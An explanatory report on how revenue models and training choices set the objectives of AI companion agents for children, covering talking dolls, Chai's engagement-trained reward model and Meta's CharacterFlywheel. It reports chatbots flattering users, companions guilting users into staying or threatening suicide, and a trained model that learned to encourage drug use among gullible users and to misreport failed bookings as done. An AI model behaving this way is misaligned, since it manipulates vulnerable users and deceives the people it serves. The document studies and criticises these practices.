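# Commercial Incentives in AI Companions for Children: How Their Objectives Are Set and Constrained

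## How a children's companion agent gets its objectives

A companion agent is a conversational AI system designed to maintain a relationship with its user over many conversations. It may speak through a toy or appear as a character in an app or on a website. Children (people under 18, unless a law or study uses another age) talk to such agents about school, games and worries, and the agent may greet them the next day by mentioning something they said. How the company behind an agent earns money can affect what the agent says.

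The objective of a children's companion agent is whatever its makers built, trained or instructed it to achieve. It need not be written down. If engineers keep whichever version of a chatbot people talk to longest, long conversations are its objective in practice, even if the company announces a different one.

Writers on the subject make claims about what a company has demonstrably done, what it has a financial incentive to do, and what critics fear it will do. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

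### Products and companies

An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Miko, a plastic robot with educational games, has the tagline "Built to be your new best friend" (NPR, *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a safety survey by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), reports that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the technology behind adult chatbots. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* puts the market at $3.1 billion and Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* puts it at nearly $35 billion, presumably because they count different things.

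Companion apps let phone users choose or design a character to befriend or date. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five of the most popular: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. None is a children's product, but in a survey it cites of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on any subject and become companions only when some people use them that way. OpenAI has warned that it does not intend ChatGPT for children under 13. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Duckworth's office, cites this warning against toy makers. Statutes, including California's Adam's Law, define companion chatbots in their own terms.

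Several companies can be involved in producing a single sentence from a toy. The brand is the company whose name is on the box. The operator offers the agent to the family, runs the parents' app, writes the toy's instructions and decides what to store. When a child asks a plush bear why the moon follows the car, the operator's software sends the recording to a server, turns the speech into text and passes the text to a model provider, whose language model composes the answer. Data processors host, transcribe or analyse the recordings for the operator. One company may fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

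It is often hard for outsiders to tell which company does what, and a parent in a shop has little chance of knowing. FoloToy's teddy bear ran on an OpenAI model, according to Public Citizen's *AI During the Holiday*, while BubblePal, which clips onto a stuffed animal, runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to the Hastings Center essay. Google forbids developers to put its AI into products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys sold online and marketed as using Google's Gemini, Futurism reported. In a letter that Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published in February, two United States senators, who had first written to Miko two months earlier, asked the company which AI models its products use and which third parties receive the data.

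### What each source of income rewards

The table below is reasoning about incentives. It does not record what any company has done.

| Source of income | When the company earns | Behaviour it rewards | Where the child's interest can agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device price | Once, at the sale | Appeal in the shop and in reviews; little talk afterwards | The maker gains nothing by prolonging play |
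| Subscription | Each time the parent renews | Anything that makes cancelling unattractive, from visible learning to attachment | The parent renews because the child is learning |
| In-app purchases | Each time someone buys coins, outfits or features | Offers at moments of high interest | The parent approves a purchase of lasting use |
| Advertising | Each time a user sees or acts on an advertisement | Long, frequent sessions; talk that leads towards products | Weak, since the advertiser is the customer |
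| Data | When recordings improve a product or go to partners | Personal disclosure | Speech recognition gets better at understanding children |
| Licensed characters | Through royalties and related merchandise | Fondness for the character; talk about its films and toys | The owner has a reputation to protect |

Once the family has paid for the device, every conversation adds to the maker's computing costs and brings in no revenue, so a company that lives on toy sales alone has little financial reason to keep the child interested for more than a few weeks. Children seem to lose interest anyway. Caixin Global (2026) lists disengagement after the novelty wears off among the troubles of Chinese AI toy makers. The toy company Curio (2026) wrote on its own blog that a flashy toy's burst of engagement rarely lasts more than a few weeks, and that software updates could give an AI toy new features.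 Updates also cost money, which makes monthly income attractive. According to Moneywise, three of the four toys in PIRG's test have a paid subscription or have one planned.

The argument that a company's interests align with its users' is strongest for subscriptions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people will want to keep paying for ChatGPT if it helps them. When the user is a child, someone else pays, and this can help. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, polled parents about AI toys. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that 70% called help with learning extremely or very important, while only 22% wanted the toy to be a companion and 56% explicitly did not. A company that has to satisfy these parents has good reason to build a product that teaches children and then doesn't try to keep them engaged.

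The argument depends on parents cancelling when the toy fails to teach, but parents may also renew because their child cries when the bear falls silent. Common Sense Media found toys that present themselves as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month, and concluded that companionship is "the actual business model". It inferred this from the toys' design and pricing. Its testers talked to three toys through accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13, and did not see the makers' internal targets.

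Subscription businesses do not always benefit from more use. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* points out that each extra chat adds to Character.AI's computing costs, while its main subscription stays at $9.99 a month. Under a flat fee, the most profitable customer is one who pays but rarely chats. A cap on free use gives the company a reason to encourage more use, because every minute brings the family closer to the paywall.

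In-app purchases work on a shorter cycle. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested use virtual currencies, which obscure how much real money users have spent. Linky placed its daily gift of currency on the subscription screen, so users collecting it would probably see the prices every day. Replika put the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. Rauh and colleagues count these designs as dark patterns, which they define as any interface that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. Their definition is broader than the usual legal one, which covers design choices that substantially impair a user's ability to decide freely. Common Sense Media also found virtual coins and gems in children's toys.

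Contextual advertising is based on what a person is looking at or talking about now, such as an advertisement for a dinosaur kit while a child talks about dinosaurs. Behavioural advertising uses a record of the person's past behaviour or traits, and a companion agent can collect an unusually intimate one. According to the Hastings Center essay, Miko's privacy policy allows the company to share user data with advertising partners, but that does not show that anyone has used a child's conversations to target advertisements. In its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), the children's advocacy group Fairplay warned that Curio's planned subscription would let the company make personalised pitches to young children. This warning is also about what the data would make possible and does not show that the company has used it this way.

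### From business target to reply

These interests affect the child only through technical choices. Companies that run companion chatbots rarely disclose how they reward their models (*When Chatbots Accommodate*, 2026), so the best public account of those choices concerns ChatGPT. ChatGPT is not a children's toy, but a toy maker could follow the same steps.

The objectives of a children's companion agent begin with a business target. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message about competitive pressure. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target like this includes nothing about children or emotions.

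Staff then need a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as "the user benefits". Common ones are engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product (messages, minutes, sessions), and retention, the share of users who return after a given number of days. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. That inference is reasonable for an adult with a tax question, but the retention figure is the same whether a seven-year-old comes back every day because the toy explains volcanoes well or because it said yesterday that it would be lonely.

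Training is where a number can start to shape sentences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write responses to prompts, rate the responses with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. In simplified form the rating is

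R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r scores one quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and each w is the weight the company gives it. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict a rating. An operator can also use a reward model without retraining anything, by generating several replies and sending the one with the highest score. Commercial aims enter through the choice of signals and weights, most bluntly when the signal is the length of the conversation, as it was for the companion app Chai.

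A milder signal can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the resulting model became noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Reward signals based on conversation length would carry a different risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat records of people who had long and frequent exchanges with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already attached may both invite such messages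 and stay longer. But a reward model trained to predict conversation length would still rate declarations of love highly, even if they didn't cause the longer conversations.

The operator can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user normally does not see. OpenAI first responded to the overly flattering version of ChatGPT by editing its system prompt late on a Sunday night; restoring the older model took roughly another day. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with and without a structured prompt modelled on the way parents help with homework. Across 1,200 simulated exchanges, the structured version did better on readability, coherence, and the number, depth and diversity of its questions. Because the children were simulated, the results describe the agent's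 behaviour and do not show whether real children would learn more.

A prompt can just as easily encourage a companion to keep the child talking. For example, a character description might read, "You are Pip, the child's best friend. You love your time together and feel sad when it ends." The description doesn't mention money, and its writer may well have only wanted Pip to be lovable, but it still encourages the model to resist whenever the child says goodbye.

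Memory and notifications let an agent pursue its objective beyond a single conversation. With persistent memory, the agent can use earlier conversations in later ones. A tutor can pick up where the child got stuck, and a character can ask about the child's pet just as a subscription lapses. When an annotator working with Rauh and colleagues learned that a Paradot character was forming memories and clicked to see them, the app offered an upgrade. Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for turning on notifications. The toy Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a Common Sense Media tester with a stated age of 6 ignored it.

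Companies then run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate models. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. An A/B test shows which finished version did better, but not why, so a company can end up selecting for clinginess over many releases without anyone having proposed it.

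### A child says goodbye

An invented example shows how small the technical step is. A child tells a toy that she has to go, and the software has two candidate replies, A ("Have fun!") and B ("Wait, I have a secret!"). From past conversations, the operator estimates that A has a 10% chance of leading to 8 more minutes of talk and B has a 40% chance. Otherwise, the child leaves at once.

Expected minutes after A: 0.10 × 8 = 0.8

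Expected minutes after B: 0.40 × 8 = 3.2

A system scored on minutes picks B. No part of the calculation refers to guilt, to money or to the child's age.

If the operator subtracts a penalty w from the score of any reply that pressures the child to stay, A still scores 0.8 and B scores 3.2 − w, so B loses only when w exceeds 2.4. With a penalty of 2, B would still win with 1.2, and the toy would keep announcing secrets at bedtime even though the company could truthfully say that it penalises manipulation.

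The threshold for w equals the difference between the two probabilities times the minutes at stake, so if a successful secret added 20 minutes instead of 8, w would have to exceed 6. The penalty also requires a way to detect pressure. One possible label is "retention engagement", which *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour in chatbots, uses for strategies that keep a user engaged beyond answering or clarifying. If an automatic detector using that label caught replies like B only half the time, the average penalty would be w/2, and w would have to exceed 4.8 with 8 minutes at stake. A flat rule against giving a child any new reason to stay after a goodbye needs no weight, but it still needs a detector.

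Changing the metric, for example to whether the child returns the next day, may or may not help. B might score lower because an annoyed parent puts the toy away, or higher because the child lies awake wondering about the secret. Either way, an operator that gives up B loses an expected 2.4 minutes per goodbye. Those minutes bring in revenue if the company earns its money from advertising, but under a flat subscription they mostly add computing costs. Real companion apps produce farewells of this kind, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested their effect on how long people stay.

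### Why the secret works on a child

Part of a companion agent's pull comes from what researchers call a parasocial bond, an emotional attachment to a character that cannot return it. Brookings describes the parasocial bonds children develop with media characters. A companion agent answers the child, uses her name and brings up her birthday, so the attachment looks mutual to her. It is still one-sided, since the agent has no stake in her and she can lose it if the company shuts down. The bond isn't necessarily harmful, and affection for a character can make a lesson more welcome. But it gives whoever controls the character influence over the child, and it makes the product harder for a parent to cancel.

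Persuasion knowledge, the ability to recognise that a message is meant to sell or persuade and to respond accordingly, might protect her. Recognition alone isn't enough, because a child may know that a commercial is meant to sell her cereal and still beg for it. Television at least gives clues, such as a break in the programme and a change of voice. In a conversation, a character she regards as a friend suggests the new story pack in the same voice it uses for the bedtime story. Reply B is even harder to recognise as persuasion because it offers nothing for sale, and an adult who is good at spotting advertisements could miss it too.

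### Reading an objective from outside

Companies seldom publish their weights or prompts, so outsiders infer a chatbot's objectives from its behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* does this by applying inverse reinforcement learning to transcripts of companion chatbots talking with vulnerable users. This method looks for the reward function that would best explain a system's observed behaviour. It can show that a chatbot acts as if its makers rewarded agreement, but not that they did, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

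For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users into continuing to talk and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call these "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", designs that exploit users' impulse to look after a relationship, benefiting the product at the user's expense. The participants were adults, and here too, the excerpts show what the companions said but not whether it came from a retention target, a character description or melodramatic fiction in the language model's training data.

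In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they monetise engagement, develop and approve characters, and use what people tell their chatbots (FTC, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the questions also cover features that make sessions longer and more frequent, especially among children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to any toy maker.

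## My Friend Cayla and Hello Barbie: scripted dolls that talked

Outsiders can check what a toy says much more easily when it speaks from a script. My Friend Cayla, a doll launched in 2014, drew much of its conversation from a list of answers stored in a phone app. In 2016 a Scandinavian consultancy extracted those answers as text, and they included dozens of lines about Disney films and theme parks. Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, also spoke from a script, but its lines came from a server that outsiders could not search.

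### How Cayla answered a question

Genesis Toys sold Cayla for about $70, for children aged 4 and up. *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids* (Roberts, 2016) reported that its marketing called the doll "a real friend". The doll was little more than a Bluetooth microphone and speaker. A child's question went to an app on a parent's phone or tablet, and software from Nuance Communications, an American speech-recognition company, turned it into text. The app looked for a pre-programmed answer. For factual questions, such as who Barack Obama is, it sent a keyword to Wikipedia, and the doll read out the result, usually a dry passage recited word for word. Weather questions went to the website Weather Underground.

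This account comes from the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), a study of Cayla, Hello Barbie and i-Que, a robot aimed at boys that Genesis made with the same technology as Cayla. The Council read the toys' legal terms and paid the consultancy Bouvet to test what the toys did. For its *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), Bouvet routed the app's internet traffic through its own computer. During recording, the app uploaded data to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its main offices, and the size of the files suggested that they contained sound. Genesis did not seem to receive any of the children's data, although its privacy policy allowed it to. Bouvet tested each app only for a limited time, so it could have missed other transfers.

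### The Disney lines

Cayla was scripted to say that its favourite film was *The Little Mermaid* and its favourite song was "Let It Go", from Disney's *Frozen*. It also said that it loved going to Disneyland and wanted to visit Epcot, another Disney park. MediaPost's *Connected Toys Violate Children's Privacy Law, Advocates Say* quotes these examples from a complaint by American campaigners. The doll could give the same answer to every child who asked, so this kind of promotion needed no data about the child.

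The evidence that a commercial deal lay behind the lines is weaker than the evidence that the doll spoke them. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that ToyQuest, the company behind the app, had licensing agreements with Disney and with the children's channel Nickelodeon, whose cartoons also came up in the toys' answers. It concluded that Cayla's praise for *The Little Mermaid* "can be a case of marketing". But a toy company usually pays for a licence to use somebody else's characters, so a licensing agreement does not show that Disney paid for the praise. A scriptwriter may also have picked *Frozen* because it was so popular with four-year-olds in 2014. Davis (2016), in *FTC Complaint Focuses on Data Privacy of Internet-Connected Toys*, found it unclear whether Genesis had any agreement with Disney, and neither company had answered her request for comment.

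Parents got long terms of use but no warning about the Disney lines. According to Davis, the terms appeared in small type when a parent downloaded the app and ran to more than 3,800 words. To confirm that they were adults, users had to add 11 and 16, and MediaPost reports that the question never changed. The user agreement's link to a privacy policy led back to Cayla's front page. The policy that the Council eventually found let Genesis target advertisements using personally identifiable information and treated viewing an advertisement as consent to possible data collection by the advertiser. The Council objected that families had already paid a significant price for the doll. It did not report seeing Genesis use the child's data in this way, and Nuance said that it did not sell voice data for marketing or advertising.

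One mother Davis interviewed, Jennifer Babich, had heard her daughter and Cayla talk about Disney. The girl had raised the subject herself, just after a family trip to the theme park. "It didn't feel like it was product placement," Babich said. She may have been right, but a line written to promote a park would probably have sounded just as natural, and she had no way to see the script.

### Washington and Bonn

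On 6 December 2016 the Council sent its findings to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman. Its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016) included the extracted answers in appendices, one of which was titled "Advertising in the toys". The Council asked whether the answers broke the Norwegian Marketing Control Act's rules on marketing aimed at children.

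On the same day, four American groups filed a complaint against Genesis and Nuance with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay. The law firm Klein Moynihan Turco's *FTC Complaint Filed Against IoT Businesses* (2016) describes two legal grounds. Under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, the groups alleged that the companies had collected recordings without proper notice or parental consent and had not complied with parents' requests to delete them. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, they objected to the weak Bluetooth security, the use of children's voices to improve Nuance's products for military and police customers, and the failure to disclose that the dolls promoted Disney.

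The campaigners' announcement, Fairplay's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016), added that young children would find it difficult to recognise the Disney lines as advertising. The argument holds without a contract with Disney, since a child who mistakes a sales message for a friend's opinion is misled either way. A contract would have made it much stronger, though, and the groups asked the FTC to find out whether one existed.

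The FTC promised to "carefully review" the complaint, according to EPIC (2017), and by then Walmart, Toys "R" Us and stores across Europe had withdrawn the toys. In July 2017 the advertising industry's watchdog for children's advertising also referred Genesis to the FTC, because the company had not substantively answered its questions about privacy (BBB National Programs' *CARU Refers Genesis Toys, Maker of Cayla ‘Connected’ Doll, to FTC* (2017)). That December, campaigners were still calling on the FTC to act (Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children* (2017)).

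The German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned Cayla on 17 February 2017 as a hidden listening device under section 90 of the Telecommunications Act. The section covers objects that pass for something else and are, for that reason or because of how they work, particularly suitable for intercepting private speech without the speaker noticing. Bouvet had shown that a stranger's phone could pair with the doll from up to 13 metres away in open space, without a code or a button press, and use it as a microphone. The doll was banned even though its necklace lit up when the microphone was on.

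The Bundesnetzagentur also warned that a company could use such a toy to advertise directly to the child or the parents, but Section 90 does not make that an offence. Cayla's lines about Disney had no bearing on whether the section covered the doll, which would have fallen outside it without a radio transmitter. The best-known legal action against Cayla therefore did not settle any question about commercial speech from toys.

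### Hello Barbie's 8,000 lines

Mattel made Hello Barbie with ToyTalk, a San Francisco start-up that supplied the software. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to ToyTalk's servers. Software there converted it to text, analysed it and selected a reply written by ToyTalk and Mattel writers, all in under a second, according to Vlahos (2015), who watched a demonstration. The doll could also mention things from earlier conversations, such as a football game. KUNC (2015) reported about 8,000 recorded replies, and writers kept adding lines after the doll went on sale.

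The writers' stated goal was companionship. WHYY's *Hello Barbie ‘smart doll’ still more fake than a kid’s imagination* quotes one of them describing how they built Barbie's personality "from scratch into the perfect friend". They also prepared for difficult questions. If a child asked whether it believed in God, the doll might reply that a person's beliefs are very personal. Where the writers could not predict what a child would say, they could use a reply that suited almost anything. When the doll asked Bouvet's testers for their favourite colour, it would sometimes call the colour nice whatever they had said.

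ToyTalk's privacy terms restricted advertising more than Cayla's did. ToyTalk promised that neither it nor third parties, including Mattel, would use the data it collected to advertise to children. It could still use parents' information to advertise new products to them, and it could give other companies transcripts of children's conversations, without the voices, for research unrelated to the doll. Parents could listen to the recordings online and delete them, but ToyTalk could also periodically clear recordings from a parent's account and keep access to them for research.

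Campaigners objected mainly to the recording. Susan Linn, who then led the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, called it "eavesdropping on a child's heart and soul". The commentator on KUNC imagined a Barbie that learned of a girl's love of unicorns and told her to ask her parents for a new product. Two mothers brought a class action against Mattel over the recordings. According to Public Citizen, they also alleged that kidSAFE, an independent company that certifies toys under COPPA, had not certified the doll, while Mattel maintained that it complied with the law.

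Mattel replied in the doll's instruction sheet that Hello Barbie was not always on. It said that the child had to hold the button, that a parent had to consent before the doll would connect, and that the recordings were used only as ToyTalk's privacy policy allowed. Bouvet's inspection supports the claim that the doll was not always on, since the microphone was physically wired to the button. The unicorn pitch would have broken ToyTalk's written promise if it had happened.

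The promise covered data but not the script. The Norwegian Consumer Council noticed that Hello Barbie often talked about its friends and pets, which Mattel also sold as separate toys. A script can promote toys this way without any recording of a child. It isn't obvious what a fair rule would be, because the characters in Barbie's fictional world are also Mattel products, and a Barbie that could never mention a friend would be a strange companion. Still, a writer could distinguish between a story that includes a friend and a line that makes the child want to own that friend's doll.

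### What an inspector would need to see

A scripted doll has a finite set of replies, so an inspector with access to the script can read them all. At ten seconds a line, one person could read Hello Barbie's 8,000 replies in about 22 hours. Reading also catches references that a search for brand names would miss, such as a favourite song that comes from a Disney film. Bouvet could read Cayla's replies because they were in the app. It could not decrypt Hello Barbie's traffic, so an inspector would have needed ToyTalk's cooperation to read that doll's script.

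An inspector needs to see both the scripted lines and the rules for choosing among them, because ten lines about Barbie's pets that are harmless once a year would amount to a marketing campaign if they came up every evening. Cayla's rules would have shown whether the doll ever brought up Disney first or only answered children who did.

The AI toys on sale since 2025 run on generative models, which compose their replies, so there is no list of lines to read. An operator that wants a plush rabbit to favour films from a partner studio can say so in one sentence of the system prompt. It can also reward the model for favouring those films during training, which leaves no sentence about the studio anywhere in the system. Or it can use retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers, and place the studio's films at the top of the results. Cayla's Wikipedia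 lookup was an early, crude version of retrieval, except that Cayla recited the text and a generative model rephrases it. With any of these methods, the rabbit might recommend a film one day and ask the next whether the child has ever wondered what mermaids eat.

| Where the preference sits | What the inspector needs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Every line, the rules for choosing lines, and dated copies of each update | Whether anyone paid for a line |
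| System prompt | Every version used, with dates, including text added for particular topics or users | How closely the model follows it |
| Reward | The signals and their weights, the instructions to human raters, and a copy of the model from before the training | Preferences that the training produced by accident |
| Retrieved text | The documents available, the ranking rules, and a log of what the model received before each reply | Whether a high rank reflects relevance or a deal |

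Without these materials, the inspector has to talk to the toy and count how often it names a partner's film. If the rabbit does this in 3% of conversations about films, the chance of hearing it at least once in 99 such conversations is 1 − 0.97⁹⁹, or about 95%. But a model trained on ordinary text will sometimes name popular films even without a commercial preference. If it would name the partner's film in 2% of conversations anyway, the inspector has to tell 3% from 2%. By the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), that takes roughly 3,800 conversations with the rabbit and as many with a version that lacks the preference, which only the operator can supply. The same one-point difference is valuable to the studio because it adds 10,000 mentions over a million conversations about films.

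Even a complete technical file would not show why the preference is there. To find out, an inspector of either kind of toy needs the contracts, including licences and any payments or discounts tied to what the toy says. The Council had all of Cayla's lines but could not establish whether Disney had paid for any of them.

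## Chai: a chatbot trained to prolong conversation

Chai Research, a start-up that runs the companion app Chai, is one of the few makers of companion agents to have published its objective. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app picked the replies most likely to keep people talking, and reports how much longer they talked. The paper is still the clearest public case of a company using engagement as a training target, although its chatbot, built on the small open model GPT-J, is long out of date.

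Chai did not make the app for children. Its users design characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, and its terms and policies mention "not safe for work" material. Still, 1% of the 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 surveyed in 2026 had used Chai, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety also found that in the third quarter of 2025 the company had no robust age checks and took no action against users below its minimum age. By March 2026 Chai had stopped offering free access in Australia.

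### How Chai picked a reply

The engineers first trained GPT-J further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then needed replies labelled as engaging or unengaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they inferred the labels from users' behavior.

Their simplest rule labeled a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. When K is 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. They also tried labels based on retries (0 if the user pressed the button for a different reply) and on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

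With these labels they trained a reward model to estimate

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

where y is the label. Under the simplest rule, R(r) is the probability that the user keeps talking after reply r. Each time a user wrote something, GPT-J generated N candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

r* = argmax R(rⱼ), for j = 1, …, N

The smallest GPT-2 reward model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of GPT-J. A company that rents its language model can also use this method.

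Continuation labels mark a reply as a failure when the user stops typing, even if the conversation ended well. If a user writes that she is off to bed and the character answers "Sleep well!", the reply gets a 0 because she stops typing. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to give higher scores to replies like the toy's bedtime secret. It is unknown whether Chai's did, because the published results cover how long people talked and how often they returned, but not what the winning replies said.

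### Longer conversations and returning users

To test the reward models, the engineers randomly assigned users to versions of the app with or without one and compared their conversations over the next twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. A reward model trained on 12 million examples with continuation labels lengthened the average conversation by 51%, compared with 21% for one trained on the same number of retry labels. Choosing among 16 candidates instead of four added roughly another 14% but multiplied the computation required. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Chai continued to use four candidates.

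Retention took longer to measure. The engineers assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 users without a reward model came back on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would mean that about 13 did. The abstract links a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%" with the rise in retention of more than 30%, but the version that achieved that retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Predicting whether people would keep talking prolonged conversations the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly affected length,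 yet it doubled the gain in retention. Optimizing for one of these common measures of engagement can therefore produce a quite different chatbot from optimizing for the other.

The average also excludes the longest conversations, because Irvine and colleagues counted only those of up to 100 messages to keep outliers from making it unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% of them, more than 6,000, had over 500. The cutoff is statistically sensible, but it removes the people for whom a prolonged conversation is most likely to be a problem. Many other conversations stopped at exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for users who did not pay.

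Chai tested its own product, and the published paper still has "X%" in place of a few results. But the groups were large and randomly assigned, and the gains in conversation length are far outside the margin of error, so there is little reason to doubt that choosing replies predicted to keep people talking makes them talk for longer. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether those people were better off.

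### Engagement training since 2023

A few months later the company published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which sets out principles for keeping user-made characters within ethical and safety standards. Chai continued to judge its models by whether people returned. A 2025 press release carried by the American television station WFMJ lists longer day-30 retention among the benefits of its newer training methods. eSafety's guide to the app warns that characters may message users who are offline and ask them to come back. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) notes that Chai was one of the companies in the Harvard study of manipulative farewells. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to Chai and twelve other companies, calling sycophantic outputs dark patterns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer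 Protection (2026). In July 2026 Chai announced annual revenue of $100 million, and its chief executive called the latest version of the app its safest yet (PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026)).

Meta has since published a much larger project of the same kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of improving engagement. Meta measured the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people chatted) and its depth (how much they chatted when they did). In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight models released to the public did better than the models they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

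Unlike Chai, Meta's engineers trained their main reward model on rankings from trained annotators, who ordered replies by how engaging they were. They also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or click a thumbs-up, but found these too easy to exploit to use directly as training rewards. Users tended to click the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model predicting those clicks gave flattery high scores. The team used these predictions only as an extra score for choosing training examples.

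Version 12 also showed that training too hard on a proxy can reduce engagement. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred this version to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta's engineers now aim to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65%. The limit stops a faulty reward model from damaging engagement, but it would not help if engagement itself were bad for some users.

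### Users who approve of the wrong things

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings when some users approve of harmful replies. Such ratings seem a safer signal than another message, because the user has to approve of the reply. A second language model played the users and supplied the feedback. In one scenario, the user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. In another, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user being able to see it.

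The chatbot began as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an ordinary safety-trained model, and at first it behaved well in almost all the scenarios. After a few rounds of training in which every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, it encouraged drug use and violence, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. Background text suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour of the 2% and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It did so even when no user was described as gullible, because other cues were enough to distinguish the two groups.

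A hypothetical example shows why training leads there. Suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement, the 98% approve only of honest advice, and each approval is worth one point. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. One that can tell the users apart and gives each group what it approves of averages 1.00. The extra 0.02 is small, but training will keep pushing the chatbot towards it as long as something in the text identifies the vulnerable users.

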